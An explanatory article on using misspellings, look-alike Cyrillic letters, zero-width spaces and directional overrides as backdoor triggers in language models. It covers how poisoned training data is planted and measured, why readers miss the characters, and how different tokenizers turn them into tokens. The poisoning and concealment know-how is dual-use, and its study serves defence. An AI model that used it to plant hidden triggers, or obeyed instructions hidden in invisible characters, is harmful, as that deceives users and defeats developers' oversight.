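# Misspellings, look-alike letters and invisible Unicode characters as backdoor triggers for language models

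## What a character-level trigger is

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that someone planted during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other input, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. A trigger can be a rare word, a whole sentence or a topic. Character-level triggers are smaller, and can be a misspelling, a look-alike letter from another alphabet or an invisible Unicode character.

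*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a simple backdoor whose trigger is a visible phrase. Khilar trained a small open model to answer questions about capital cities and to ignore wrong suggestions from the user. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. If a user guesses that the capital of Peru is Quito, the trained model answers Lima, but it agrees on Quito when the phrase comes before the question. A character-level trigger serves the same purpose as the phrase but changes the text much less.

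### One sentence altered in four ways

Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative. An attacker wants it to label any review that contains a secret mark as negative, even "The movie was good". Some possible marks rely on how computers store text.

Unicode, the standard nearly all software uses for text, gives every character a number, which the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* calls a code point. People write a code point as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits, so the Latin letter o is U+006F. A glyph is the shape a font draws for a character. UTF-8, the usual way of storing code points, uses one byte for each of the 128 ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits, common punctuation and some control codes) and two to four bytes for any other character. *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (Deng, Linsky and Wright, 2020) reports 143,859 characters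 in the March 2020 version of Unicode. With so many characters, some pairs of code points inevitably have identical or nearly identical glyphs, and some code points have no glyph.

| Version | Stored text | On screen | Code points | UTF-8 bytes | General category of the altered character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The movie was good | The movie was good | 18 | 18 | none altered |
| Misspelling | The moive was good | The moive was good | 18 | 18 | lowercase letter (Ll) |
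| Look-alike letter | The m‹U+043E›vie was good | The mоvie was good | 18 | 19 | lowercase letter (Ll) |
| Invisible character | The mo‹U+200B›vie was good | The movie was good | 19 | 21 | format (Cf) |
| Directional control | The movie was good‹U+202E› | The movie was good | 19 | 21 | format (Cf) |

A misspelling is the only one of these triggers that a careful reader could catch. In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) made misspelling triggers by inserting, deleting or substituting letters inside a word, with at most three edits. The result need not look like an error. In one of their examples, "ideas" becomes "ideal".

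In the look-alike version, the "o" in "movie" is the Cyrillic letter о (U+043E). Characters that look alike are called homoglyphs. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) built triggers by replacing letters with homoglyphs. The zero-width space (U+200B) is an invisible character that marks where a line may break. Chen and colleagues also used it, along with other zero-width characters.

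U+202E, the right-to-left override, is one of the invisible directional controls that let Arabic or Hebrew share a line with English. It makes the characters after it run from right to left, so placing it before "good" would make the screen show "doog". At the end of the sentence it has nothing to reverse, so the line looks normal.

The last column of the table gives each character's general category, which matters for defence. The Unicode Consortium assigns every code point one such category, a two-letter label for its main use. Ll covers lowercase letters in any script. Cf covers format characters, which are invisible but affect the text around them. Cc covers the 65 control codes, including the ASCII bell. A program that deletes everything in Cf and Cc would remove the zero-width space and the override, but it would leave the Cyrillic о, which is in Ll like the Latin o.

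Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer converts the stored characters, not their glyphs, into numbered units. The four altered sentences generally produce different sequences of units from the original.

### Three uses of the same characters

A report of "invisible Unicode attacks" may refer to any of three uses of these characters, one of which is a backdoor.

In a backdoor, the character is an arbitrary signal. A zero-width space has nothing to do with bad reviews, and the poisoned model outputs "negative" only because its training paired that character with that label.

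The same characters can also cause errors in a model that nobody poisoned. A filter that has learned to recognise an insult may miss it when one letter is replaced with a Cyrillic look-alike, because the altered word is not the one it learned. Deng and colleagues note that look-alike letters help text evade spam and plagiarism detectors.

Finally, a run of invisible characters can encode a message, and different messages can ask for different actions. For instance, two zero-width characters can stand for 0 and 1 and spell out any sentence in binary. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether five leading models would decode and act on instructions hidden like this, and graded 8,308 outputs. OpenAI's models tended to decode the binary scheme, while Anthropic's tended to decode a scheme that uses Unicode Tags, a set of invisible characters that mirrors ASCII.

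A defender can distinguish a backdoor from a confusing edit or a hidden message by giving the same altered text to a similar model with clean training. If the effect disappears, the cause was a backdoor, and if it remains, the cause was one of the other two. The difference matters because stripping the characters from an input removes a confusing edit or a hidden message, but a backdoor stays in the model's weights and will activate on the next input whose trigger is not removed.

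A learned response to invisible characters can also serve purposes other than attack. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, hid sequences of invisible characters in documents so that their owners could later find out whether a company had trained on them. Each mark consists of a cue and a reply, and a model that produces the reply when given the cue has probably seen the marked text. Single invisible characters worked poorly in the first trials, and the researchers settled on groups of four. The method detected 96.7% of the marked collections with no false alarms. Its mechanism is very close to that of a backdoor, but it differs in who plants it and why.

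### Measuring a backdoor

To plant a backdoor through data, the attacker writes poisoned examples, which are training examples that pair the trigger with the output the attacker wants. For the film reviews, one would be a positive review with a zero-width space in "movie" and the label "negative". *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) defines the poisoning rate as the share of such examples in the whole training set. Published rates vary widely. Chen and colleagues poisoned 3% of a sentiment dataset. Li and colleagues, whose hidden triggers included look-alike letters and machine-written sentences, needed only 27 poisoned examples to backdoor a question-answering model already trained on 92,024 clean ones.

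The poisoning rate can mislead when datasets differ in size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using far more text for the larger ones. They planted a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. This suggests that the number of documents an attacker could control is a better measure of the risk than the percentage of the corpus.

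Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Li and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big(M^*(x'_i) = y_t\big)$$

where M* is the backdoored model, x′ᵢ is the i-th of N test inputs with the trigger added, y_t is the output the attacker wants, and 𝕀 equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they do not. If 970 of 1,000 triggered reviews come back "negative", the rate is 97%.

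That figure means little if half of the 1,000 reviews were already negative. Careful experiments therefore use only inputs whose correct answer is not the target. Even then, some errors have nothing to do with the backdoor. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) inserted a trigger sentence into film reviews and gave them to two models. The backdoored model produced the attacker's label 95.97% of the time and the clean model 6.21%, so the backdoor accounts for roughly the difference.

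Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. In the same experiment, it was 93.41% for the backdoored model and 93.46% for the clean one, a difference too small for an owner to notice. For tasks other than classification, researchers use the task's usual metric instead, such as a translation quality score.

A backdoor can also fire when nobody intended it to, which is called a false activation. Yang and colleagues proposed measuring false activations in much the same way as attack success, but with text that only resembles the trigger. Their trigger was a long sentence about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema. The fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends", which could easily appear in a genuine review, set off the backdoor in 94.41% of cases. Souly and colleagues measured the reverse with near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar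 but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured how often triggers misfire on everyday text by testing backdoored models on 5,000 general queries. Single-word triggers fired on 0.8% to 1.2% of them (40 to 60 queries), and triggers of two or more words fired on 0.3% or less. For character triggers, the risk depends on the kind, because people often misspell words but very few deliberately put a Cyrillic о in an English word.

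### How the backdoor gets in

The attacker may not need access to the model. Developers use crawlers to collect much of their training text from the public web, and Li and colleagues describe an attacker who places poisoned text on websites and waits for a crawler to collect it. This attacker knows nothing about the model's design and controls less than 3% of the training data.

Attackers can also insert poisoned examples during fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. Developers often buy this data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor. They add that this route's feasibility is less studied than web poisoning's.

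The attacker may instead train the model and offer it for download. Many organisations build on models from third parties, and public repositories make it easy to publish one. This attacker controls all of the training and can edit the weights directly. For example, Yang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a finished model by changing only the embeddings of the trigger words, the lists of numbers that represent those words inside the model.

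The available defences depend on how the backdoor gets in. A developer who gathers web text or buys fine-tuning data can search it for odd characters before training. Someone who downloads a finished model has no training data to clean, so they can only examine the model or filter its inputs.

### Who supplies the trigger

A planted backdoor does nothing until the model receives the trigger. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) observe that nearly all existing backdoors require the attacker to be able to change the input while the model is in use. Their own attack is an exception because it makes one person's natural voice the trigger in speech-recognition models, so the victim activates the backdoor just by talking. With as little as two minutes of real recordings of that person, the backdoor fired on 90.2% of new clips in one model.

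Users don't normally type character triggers such as the zero-width space, so someone has to insert them. Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025), in *SteganoBackdoor*, object to much of the field for this reason, arguing that researchers have concentrated on artificial triggers because they test defences well, and have neglected triggers that occur naturally, such as the name of a person, company or topic. In their example, a company secretly pays a supplier of training data to make a model speak well of it. The trigger is the company's name, which users type thousands of times a day, and each time they get the biased answer.

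A character-level trigger can work even if ordinary users never type it, because the attacker often writes the model's input. One of Li and colleagues' test cases was the detection of abusive comments, where the person who wants to fool the model writes the comment. The same is true of spam. *Reverse CAPTCHA* points to documents, emails and web pages as places where invisible characters could reach a model unnoticed, and an assistant that summarises such material reads whatever a stranger put there. Coding assistants read source files from many contributors. Users can also pass on the trigger themselves. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a carefully prepared question, which people then copy, trigger included, into a question-answering system. An attacker who wants to sway what the general public reads, however, would do better with a name, which users may type themselves,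 than with an invisible character.

In these settings, the rarity of a character trigger helps the attacker. A backdoor tied to a well-known name fires for everyone who types the name, including people who might notice a pattern and complain. One tied to U+200B in the middle of a word fires only when somebody sends that character there, so the attacker has much closer control over when it fires and the owner has fewer chances to find it.

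## Why human readers do not see the change

Readers see an image that software draws from stored text, and different texts can produce the same image. Misspellings do change the image, so readers miss them for a different reason.

### From code points to pixels

To display text, a program converts the stored bytes into code points, then looks up each one in a font, a file that holds a set of glyphs. Microsoft's font documentation describes the table that maps each character code to a numbered glyph. Any code the font does not cover maps to glyph 0, which must be a special glyph for a missing character and often appears as an empty box.

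The next step is shaping, which turns the string of codes into an arranged sequence of glyphs. HarfBuzz is a widely used program for this. In English, shaping mostly means placing letters side by side, though some fonts draw f and i as one joined glyph. Arabic needs more work, because the form of a letter depends on its position in the word. Finally, the software converts the glyph outlines into pixels.

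Readers see the shapes a font draws, not the underlying code points. If a font draws the Latin o and the Cyrillic о with the same outline, "movie" looks the same with either letter. *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode standard, describes the link between characters and glyphs as an arbitrary mapping defined by the font and its rendering software. The standard leaves the shape of each character to the font's maker.

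### Why different letters share a shape

Latin, Greek and Cyrillic letters resemble one another because all three scripts descend from Phoenician (Whistler, 2023). Whistler explains that Unicode keeps them separate partly because older character sets already did, so a merged set could not have exchanged text reliably with existing data. Separate code points also let software convert capitals to lowercase correctly. The lowercase of B is b in Latin, β in Greek and в in Cyrillic, and if the three capitals shared a code point, software would have to guess from the surrounding text which one to use. Whistler mentions a character set for mobile phones that did merge the Greek capitals with their Latin look-alikes, but it had no lowercase Greek.

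Drawing the shared shapes alike makes an English name look better in a Russian sentence and lets font makers use one outline for several letters. Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024) point out in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* that Unicode's published data lists some pairs that fonts are meant to draw with the same glyph. Other pairs are easy to confuse, but how similar they look depends on the font. They used only pairs meant to share a glyph when they disguised program code to test GPT models.

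The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) gives an example of how look-alike letters can fool a programmer. A short program appears to set every number in a grid to zero. It clears only the diagonal, because the inner loop counts with a variable named with the Cyrillic letter і, while the line that writes the zeros uses the Latin i.

People also mix up look-alike letters by accident. A programmer who wants to type the name HTTPОтвет ("HTTP response", half in Russian) may forget to switch keyboard layouts, notice a few letters later, and delete only the letters that look wrong, leaving the Latin O. The program then fails to compile when the name appears elsewhere with a Cyrillic О, and "no amount of time spent looking at the code will reveal it".

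### Characters that draw nothing

Invisible characters exist because some writing systems and programs require instructions in the text that add no visible mark. The zero-width non-joiner (U+200C), for example, stops two letters from joining and is part of normal Persian spelling.

The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* recommends what software should show when it doesn't support these instructions. Spaces and tabs should leave a blank. Characters that Unicode classes as "default ignorable", which include the zero-width space and the directional controls, should draw nothing and take up no width. Everything else should appear as a missing-character glyph. Under the second rule, a Persian reader with an old program sees normal words, without a box wherever the writer used a non-joiner.

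Some of these characters are invisible only part of the time. The soft hyphen (U+00AD) marks a place where a word may break across lines. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, "therapist" contains a soft hyphen after "ther" but looks like the ordinary word. If the line breaks there, a hyphen appears, so a reader could expose the character by narrowing the window.

The ASCII control codes, some of which Chen and colleagues proposed as triggers, are a less settled case. Davis (2008), in *Default Ignorables*, argued that software should show a missing-character glyph for them, because their presence means something is wrong with the text. Yet a participant in a 2014 discussion, *Characters that should be displayed?*, observed that no major browser displayed them. A bell character in the middle of a word would then have been invisible on a web page, even though the standard recommended showing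 it.

### Controls that change the order

Unicode stores text in reading order, and software rearranges it for display where necessary, using a procedure that the Unicode Consortium (2025) specifies. Letters have a built-in direction, so a Hebrew word in an English sentence runs from right to left without any extra characters. Directional controls are characters for text where the built-in directions give the wrong result, such as a part number that mixes English letters, Hebrew letters and digits. One kind of control, the override, changes the displayed order but not the stored order, and it lasts until another control ends it or the paragraph ends.

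An attacker can use the right-to-left override character (U+202E) to show a reader one sentence while storing another. If the stored text is "The movie was ‹U+202E›doog", the reader sees "The movie was good", but a model receives the control character and "doog". Wen and colleagues reversed part of a program's code and added overrides so that it looked normal. They also give the example of a file stored as photo_high_re‹U+202E›gnp.js, which is a JavaScript program, but its name on screen ends in .png, like a picture's. Because of such security problems, the Unicode Consortium advises avoiding overrides wherever possible.

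### What people notice

A misspelling is visible on the screen, but readers can miss it because they generally read for meaning. They recognise familiar words quickly, with help from the context, and rarely check each letter. "Moive" is easy to take for "movie" because it has the same letters, with the first and last in place. A proofreader is more likely to catch it than someone deciding whether a review is positive. Changing "ideas" to "ideal" is harder to catch because both are correct English words, so the error shows only in the meaning of the sentence.

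Chen and colleagues, by contrast, thought readers would easily spot misspellings, so they developed invisible triggers. They then asked ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare 700 pairs of clean and triggered texts, 100 for each of seven kinds of trigger. Workers gave a pair 2 points if the meaning was the same, 1 if it had changed acceptably and 0 if it had changed significantly. The invisible characters scored highest, 81.8% higher than random misspellings. Chen and colleagues also report that triggers at the start of a text were the easiest to detect, while those in the middle tended to go unnoticed.

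The scores measure whether the meaning survived, not how many workers would have spotted a misspelling if asked to look for one. For the invisible characters, the result was almost inevitable because the web page showed the workers two identical texts. Chen and colleagues got a very different result when they measured similarity of meaning with a language model, which scored character-level triggers lowest. They suggest that the model could not connect the altered words with any meaning.

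*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people read text with visible changes. Six university employees and students tried to restore altered English sentences, with 60 to 120 sentences in each condition. The mildest condition added accents to 40% or 80% of the letters, such as ĉ for c. Participants restored 75% of these sentences exactly, compared with 72.5% of unaltered sentences that they copied exactly. Even when harder substitutions affected 80% of the characters, they recovered at least 93% of the text.

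The accents were easy to see, so these results show that people can read altered text, not that they fail to notice the change. The unaltered sentences are better evidence about attention. More than a quarter of the copies contained a mistake, typically a misspelling or the wrong kind of quotation mark, although the participants had the correct text in front of them. People who can miss such mistakes in their own copying could easily miss a planted one.

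Whether readers notice look-alike and invisible characters depends more on the software that delivers and displays the text than on the readers themselves. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* by sending messages from one Samsung phone to another and to an iPhone, using both SMS and RCS, its internet-based successor. They sent ten messages for each combination of type of change, message service and receiving phone. Messages with invisible characters or look-alike letters arrived intact and looked the same on Android and iOS. The right-to-left override failed because the sending app corrupted it while composing the message.

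The check covered too few devices to show how often other phones or apps would behave differently. It does show that two of the changes can reach an ordinary user through an ordinary channel with no visible sign. Websites and PDF files handle these characters in their own ways.

### How the change can become visible

Readers can sometimes spot a look-alike letter because of the font. If the font has no Cyrillic letters, the software may show a box or use the letter from another font, and a Cyrillic о from another font can look slightly heavier or wider than the letters around it.

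Programmers have better tools for finding invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium recommends that code editors offer a mode that shows them, and gives examples of programs that already mark some. Notepad marks a zero-width non-joiner with a thin vertical bar. Visual Studio Code outlines characters that carry a variation selector, an invisible code that requests an alternative form of the character before it. JDriven's *Trojans in your source code* (2021) describes how the code editor IntelliJ and the code-sharing site GitHub flag directional controls with visible markers or warnings.

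Look-alike letters are harder to flag. A text editor could highlight every letter that resembles an ASCII one, but the Unicode Consortium advises against it. Ordinary Russian and Greek text is full of such letters, and people who write in those languages would soon turn the highlighting off.

Everyday software can also reveal these changes, but each method misses some of them. The table shows the results of four checks on the altered versions of "The movie was good" from the previous section.

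| Check | "moive" | Cyrillic о in "movie" | Zero-width space in "movie" | Override after "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell checker | Flags the word | Usually flags the word | Depends on the program | Depends on the program |
| Search for "movie" | Usually finds nothing | Usually finds nothing | Depends on the program | Finds the word |
| Character count | Unchanged | Unchanged | One more | One more |
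| UTF-8 bytes | Same bytes in a different order | D0 BE in place of 6F | E2 80 8B added | E2 80 AE added |

Search results vary for invisible characters because some programs skip them when comparing text. The Unicode Consortium tells software to skip directional controls in this way. If a search fails to find a word that is visible on the screen, that is a good reason to investigate, but a successful search is only weak evidence that the text is unchanged. Only the byte view shows all four changes, and most people would need to compare it with the original to understand it.

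A strange word count can also be a clue. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) ran a short sentence with emojis and look-alike letters through three programs that linguists use to analyse text. A person would count eight items, but one program counted nine and the other two counted 13.

Whether a character is invisible depends on the display. The Unicode Consortium explains that plain text has no fixed appearance, so two programs may show the same characters differently. The Mechanical Turk workers saw nothing unusual because they read the text on a web page. An editor that marks zero-width characters would have shown them the trigger. Someone who checks training data by reading it in a browser may likewise miss characters that the model will receive.

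## How tokenizers turn altered characters into distinctive tokens

A tokenizer converts text into the numbers a language model receives, so an altered character can act as a trigger only if it changes those numbers. Some tokenizers delete zero-width spaces first, so the model receives the same numbers as for clean text. Others turn a zero-width space into tokens that hardly ever appear in the middle of an English word. The same poisoned file can therefore plant a backdoor in one model and fail in another.

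### The four stages

Most tokenizers work in four stages. The first is clean-up, which may lowercase the text, strip accents or delete some characters. The tokenizer then splits the text into words, usually at spaces and punctuation marks, and splits each word into subwords, which can be anything from a single byte to a whole word. Finally, it replaces each subword with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model learns a separate set of internal values for each entry in the vocabulary. The Latin o and the Cyrillic о have different entries, so the model's input doesn't show that they look alike.

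*Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training* (2025) describes the usual ways to build a subword vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new piece. WordPiece also merges pairs, but picks the pair that makes the training text most probable. The Unigram method starts with a large set of candidate pieces and compares the probabilities of different ways to split a word.

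All of these methods give common words their own tokens and split rare strings into smaller pieces. "Movie" is common enough to be a single token in most English vocabularies, but an altered version of the word is split into several.

### Whole-word vocabularies

Many older models do not split words into subwords. Their developers list and number the words in the training text. *Hidden Backdoors* (Li et al.) explains that all other words share one number, which is one more than the size of the list. That number represents the unknown token, [UNK].

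Suppose the list has only four words: the (1), movie (2), was (3) and good (4). Any other word becomes 5. The clean sentence becomes 1 2 3 4. It becomes 1 5 3 4 if "movie" is misspelled as "moive", written with a Cyrillic о or interrupted by a zero-width space. The zero-width space doesn't split the word because most software doesn't treat it as a space, despite its name.

A model cannot distinguish between words that have been replaced by the unknown token. *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) gives the example of "Liam meets Noel", which becomes "UNK meets UNK" if neither name is in the vocabulary. The paper's word-based models had vocabularies of 25,000 entries, so many ordinary names and typing errors would have shared the token with any planted trigger.

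This can help an attacker who uses misspellings. Chen and colleagues made their basic misspellings with random edits, so different poisoned reviews could contain different errors. A word vocabulary gives nearly all those errors the same number, so the model receives a consistent signal even though the edits vary. The exception is an edit that produces another real word, such as "ideal", which has its own ordinary token.

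Some systems discard unknown words. The altered sentence then becomes "The was good", and a backdoor would have to be triggered by a missing word instead of an unusual one.

Pajola and Conti showed that one invisible character is enough to make a whole word unknown to a model with a word-level vocabulary. They inserted zero-width characters into the negative words of negative tweets and measured the share of tweets that an unpoisoned sentiment model labelled positive. When words outside the vocabulary were replaced with an unknown token, inserting one character per word raised the share from 6.25% to 37.29%. Inserting one between every two letters had about the same effect (36.62%), because a single character had already made the word unknown.

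In a model that read the tweets letter by letter, by contrast, each invisible character added another unknown token. The error rate rose from 7.57% to 12.53% with one invisible character per word and to 21.34% with many. A letter-based model that discarded unknown characters was unaffected because it received the original text.

### BERT and the zero-width space

Many backdoor experiments target BERT, a 2018 Google model that uses a WordPiece vocabulary. Chen and colleagues, who tested both BERT and an older word-by-word design, write that a zero-width character turns the word containing it into [UNK]. That is true of a word vocabulary, but BERT's standard tokenizer deletes the character before splitting the text into tokens.

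Before splitting text, Hugging Face's code for BERT goes through it character by character. It drops the null character, the replacement character (U+FFFD) and all control characters, and changes every kind of white space to an ordinary space. The newer code in *tokenizers 0.22.2*, available on Docs.rs, counts as control characters the Unicode categories Cc and Cf, unassigned code points and those reserved for private use. It treats tabs and line breaks as white space.

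The zero-width space is in Unicode's format category (Cf), so BERT's tokenizer removes it under the standard settings, and "The mo‹U+200B›vie was good" produces the same tokens as the clean sentence. A poisoned training review with this trigger therefore becomes a clean review with a wrong label, which may make the model slightly less accurate but can't teach it the trigger. At test time, the model receives the same tokens with or without the trigger.

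More than one program does this clean-up. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* documentation lists it as on by default, and *Class BertTokenizer*, from the separate Apache OpenNLP library, describes removing control characters as part of the reference BERT procedure.

Chen and colleagues' claim can still hold for BERT if someone turns the clean-up off. Hugging Face's code has a setting that skips it and only splits the text at spaces before WordPiece runs. The zero-width space then stays inside "movie", and the word becomes [UNK] unless the vocabulary contains that character. A zero-width trigger that works on a BERT model must have gone through such a setup or a different tokenizer.

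A third result is possible with TensorFlow's *text.FastBertNormalizer*, which replaces control characters with spaces instead of deleting them. If it treats the zero-width space as a control character, the model receives two words, "mo" and "vie". One program that prepares text for BERT can therefore preserve a trigger that another removes, and a developer who trains with one and deploys with the other may change the backdoor by accident.

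The default clean-up misses variation selectors, which are invisible but belong to neither Cc nor Cf. Unicode classes them as non-spacing marks (Mn), a category that also contains combining accents. By default, BERT's tokenizer strips these marks only when it lowercases the text, which it does for uncased models but not for cased ones. A variation selector therefore disappears from the input of an uncased model but can survive in a cased one. Some visible changes are handled the same way, so "mövie" becomes "movie" for the uncased model and remains "mövie" for the cased one.

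### When a Cyrillic letter becomes [UNK]

The Cyrillic о passes through BERT's clean-up, so the altered word reaches WordPiece intact. What happens next depends on the vocabulary.

WordPiece looks for the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word. For "mоvie" spelled with a Cyrillic "о", it tries the whole word, then drops one letter at a time from the end until it reaches "m", which is in the vocabulary. It then searches again from the second letter, adding the prefix ## to mark a piece that continues a word. If the vocabulary contains "##о" with the Cyrillic letter, the search goes on to "##vie" and the word becomes three tokens. If it doesn't, the tokenizer discards the "m" and outputs [UNK] for the whole word.

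In *Hidden Backdoors*, Li and colleagues present the unknown token, [UNK], as the normal result of a look-alike letter. They put look-alikes in the word "awful" and ran "I love these awful 80's summer camp movies" through Hugging Face's BERT tokenizer. "Awful" became [UNK], while the other words stayed the same. For comparison, they split the word with a space, an edit used by TextBugger, an earlier method of fooling unpoisoned models. "Awf ul" became the known tokens "aw", "##f" and "ul".

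Not every BERT tokenizer turns Cyrillic words into [UNK]. Ács, Lévai and Kornai (2021), in *Evaluating Transferability of BERT Models on Uralic Languages*, ran several BERT tokenizers on Erzya, a language of Russia written in Cyrillic. The Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian versions turned 97.5% of distinct Erzya words into [UNK], while the cased English version turned 0.0%. The English version split words with an average of 7.3 letters into an average of 7.2 pieces, almost one per letter.

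For that to happen, the English vocabulary must contain common Cyrillic letters as pieces that can continue a word. The tokenizer should then split "movie" with one Cyrillic о into "m", "##о" and one or more pieces for "vie". The letters probably entered the vocabulary from foreign names and words in English Wikipedia, which is how a comment in Hugging Face's code explains the vocabulary's Chinese characters.

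The two findings are compatible. Li and colleagues took their look-alikes from Unicode's published list, which offers several substitutes for each letter. The substitutes for "e" include the common Cyrillic е but also an Abkhazian letter, the "estimated" sign found on packaging, and a blackletter e. A single character outside the tokenizer's vocabulary turns the whole word into [UNK]. Li and colleagues' tokenizer also lowercased its output, so its vocabulary was probably not the cased one that Ács and colleagues tested.

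Li and colleagues' attack worked better with three replaced letters than with one. This also suggests that replacing one letter didn't always produce [UNK], because if it had, replacing more letters in the same word would have made no difference. This is only weak evidence, since longer replacements could also have extended into a neighbouring word and made that unknown too.

Even a Latin letter can produce [UNK] if the vocabulary lacks it. Finnish and Hungarian both use Latin letters, but the Finnish BERT turned 48.3% of distinct Hungarian words into [UNK] because its vocabulary lacked some accented ones. To predict how a tokenizer will handle a particular character, a developer has to look for it in the vocabulary file, including the form that begins with ##.

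### SentencePiece, with and without bytes

SentencePiece is a tokenizer program that can use either BPE or Unigram. It treats spaces as part of the text and writes them as a visible mark, ▁ (U+2581), so the clean sentence "The movie was good" typically becomes "▁The", "▁movie", "▁was" and "▁good". The misspelling "moive" breaks into known fragments such as "▁mo" and "ive".

XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model with a SentencePiece tokenizer, loses less of a word than BERT does when a character is outside the vocabulary. Ács and colleagues report that it loses only the unknown character and splits the rest of the word into pieces. If an unknown look-alike replaced the "o" in "movie", the tokenizer would keep "▁m" and "vie", with either an unknown token or nothing between them.

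SentencePiece also does its own clean-up, which by default changes the zero-width space to an ordinary space, so "mo‹U+200B›vie" becomes "▁mo" and "▁vie". A model could still learn that split as a trigger, although accidentally typing a space in the middle of "movie" would produce the same tokens.

Developers can avoid unknown tokens by turning on byte fallback, as the developers of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B did. The vocabulary then includes a token for each of the 256 possible bytes. A character in the vocabulary still gets a single token, and the tokenizer splits any other character into its UTF-8 bytes, with one token per byte. A Cyrillic о that is missing from the vocabulary becomes D0 and BE, and a zero-width space that isn't removed during clean-up becomes E2, 80 and 8B.

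### Byte-level BPE

GPT-2 and many later models use byte-level BPE, which first converts text to bytes and then merges them into larger tokens. Because the vocabulary includes every possible byte, the tokenizer can represent any character without an unknown token.

Changing one letter can break a word into several tokens. Suppose a tokenizer has learned to join "m" and "o" into "mo", "v" and "i" into "vi", "vi" and "e" into "vie", and finally "mo" and "vie" into "movie". It has also learned "ive" from words like "active".

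The clean word starts as the bytes 6D 6F 76 69 65, which merge into the single token "movie". The misspelling "moive" merges only as far as "mo" and "ive". The look-alike version has a Cyrillic о, so its bytes are 6D D0 BE 76 69 65. The m stays a separate token because there is no Latin o to merge with, while the end still merges into "vie". D0 and BE merge if the tokenizer's training data included enough Cyrillic text. The zero-width version becomes "mo", then one to three tokens for the bytes E2 80 8B, then "vie".

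Many GPT-style tokenizers group neighbouring letters before merging them. The zero-width space isn't a letter, so it would separate "mo" from "vie" whatever the merge rules. The Cyrillic о is a letter, so it stays in the same group as its Latin neighbours, but merges learned from English words can't join letters across it.

*Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) explains why altered words break into such short pieces. Standard Cyrillic letters take two bytes each and are scarce in the mostly English text that developers usually build vocabularies from, so the tokenizer learns fewer and shorter merges for them.

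A trigger that always uses the same letter may still produce different tokens, because tokenization also depends on the letter's position in a word. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) describes tokens that contain only part of a character, such as a space joined to the byte D0. Many Cyrillic letters begin with D0, so this token can start many different words. The Cyrillic а (D0 B0) may therefore become "space plus D0" followed by B0 at the start of a word, but not inside a word, where no space precedes it.

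These tokenizers' output shows each byte as a printable character, following a GPT-2 convention described in OCaml's *package brot*. A space appears as Ġ, the Cyrillic о as Ð¾, and the zero-width space as âĢĭ. The last two look like corrupted text, but in a list of tokens they are a visible sign that a word was altered.

### One shared token or a rare sequence

The table shows how each design tokenizes "movie". The other words in the sentence keep their usual tokens. The exact English fragments vary between vocabularies. The two SentencePiece rows assume that the vocabulary lacks both the Cyrillic letter and the zero-width space, and that only the version without byte fallback uses the default clean-up.

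| Design | Clean | "moive" | Cyrillic о | Zero-width space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vocabulary | movie | [UNK] | [UNK] | [UNK] |
| BERT's WordPiece, cased English, default clean-up | movie | mo, ##ive | m, ##о, ##vie | movie |
| SentencePiece without byte fallback | ▁movie | ▁mo, ive | ▁m, unknown, vie | ▁mo, ▁vie |
| SentencePiece with byte fallback | ▁movie | ▁mo, ive | ▁m, D0, BE, vie | ▁mo, E2, 80, 8B, vie |
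| Byte-level BPE | Ġmovie | Ġmo, ive | Ġm, Ð¾, vie | Ġmo, âĢĭ, vie |

When a tokenizer replaces an altered word with [UNK], the token doesn't show which character caused the replacement. An attacker can therefore use any character outside the vocabulary, and a different one each time. But an unfamiliar emoji or a foreign name may also become [UNK], so a backdoor triggered by [UNK] alone risks false activations. For the same reason, a defender who examines only the tokens can't distinguish a planted trigger from a rare surname.

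The signal is much more specific when the altered word breaks into its own sequence of tokens. The Cyrillic о and the Greek omicron both look like a Latin o, but their UTF-8 encodings, D0 BE and CE BF, share no bytes, so a model that has learned to respond to one may ignore the other. Such a sequence is easy to learn as a signal because it hardly ever appears in ordinary training text.

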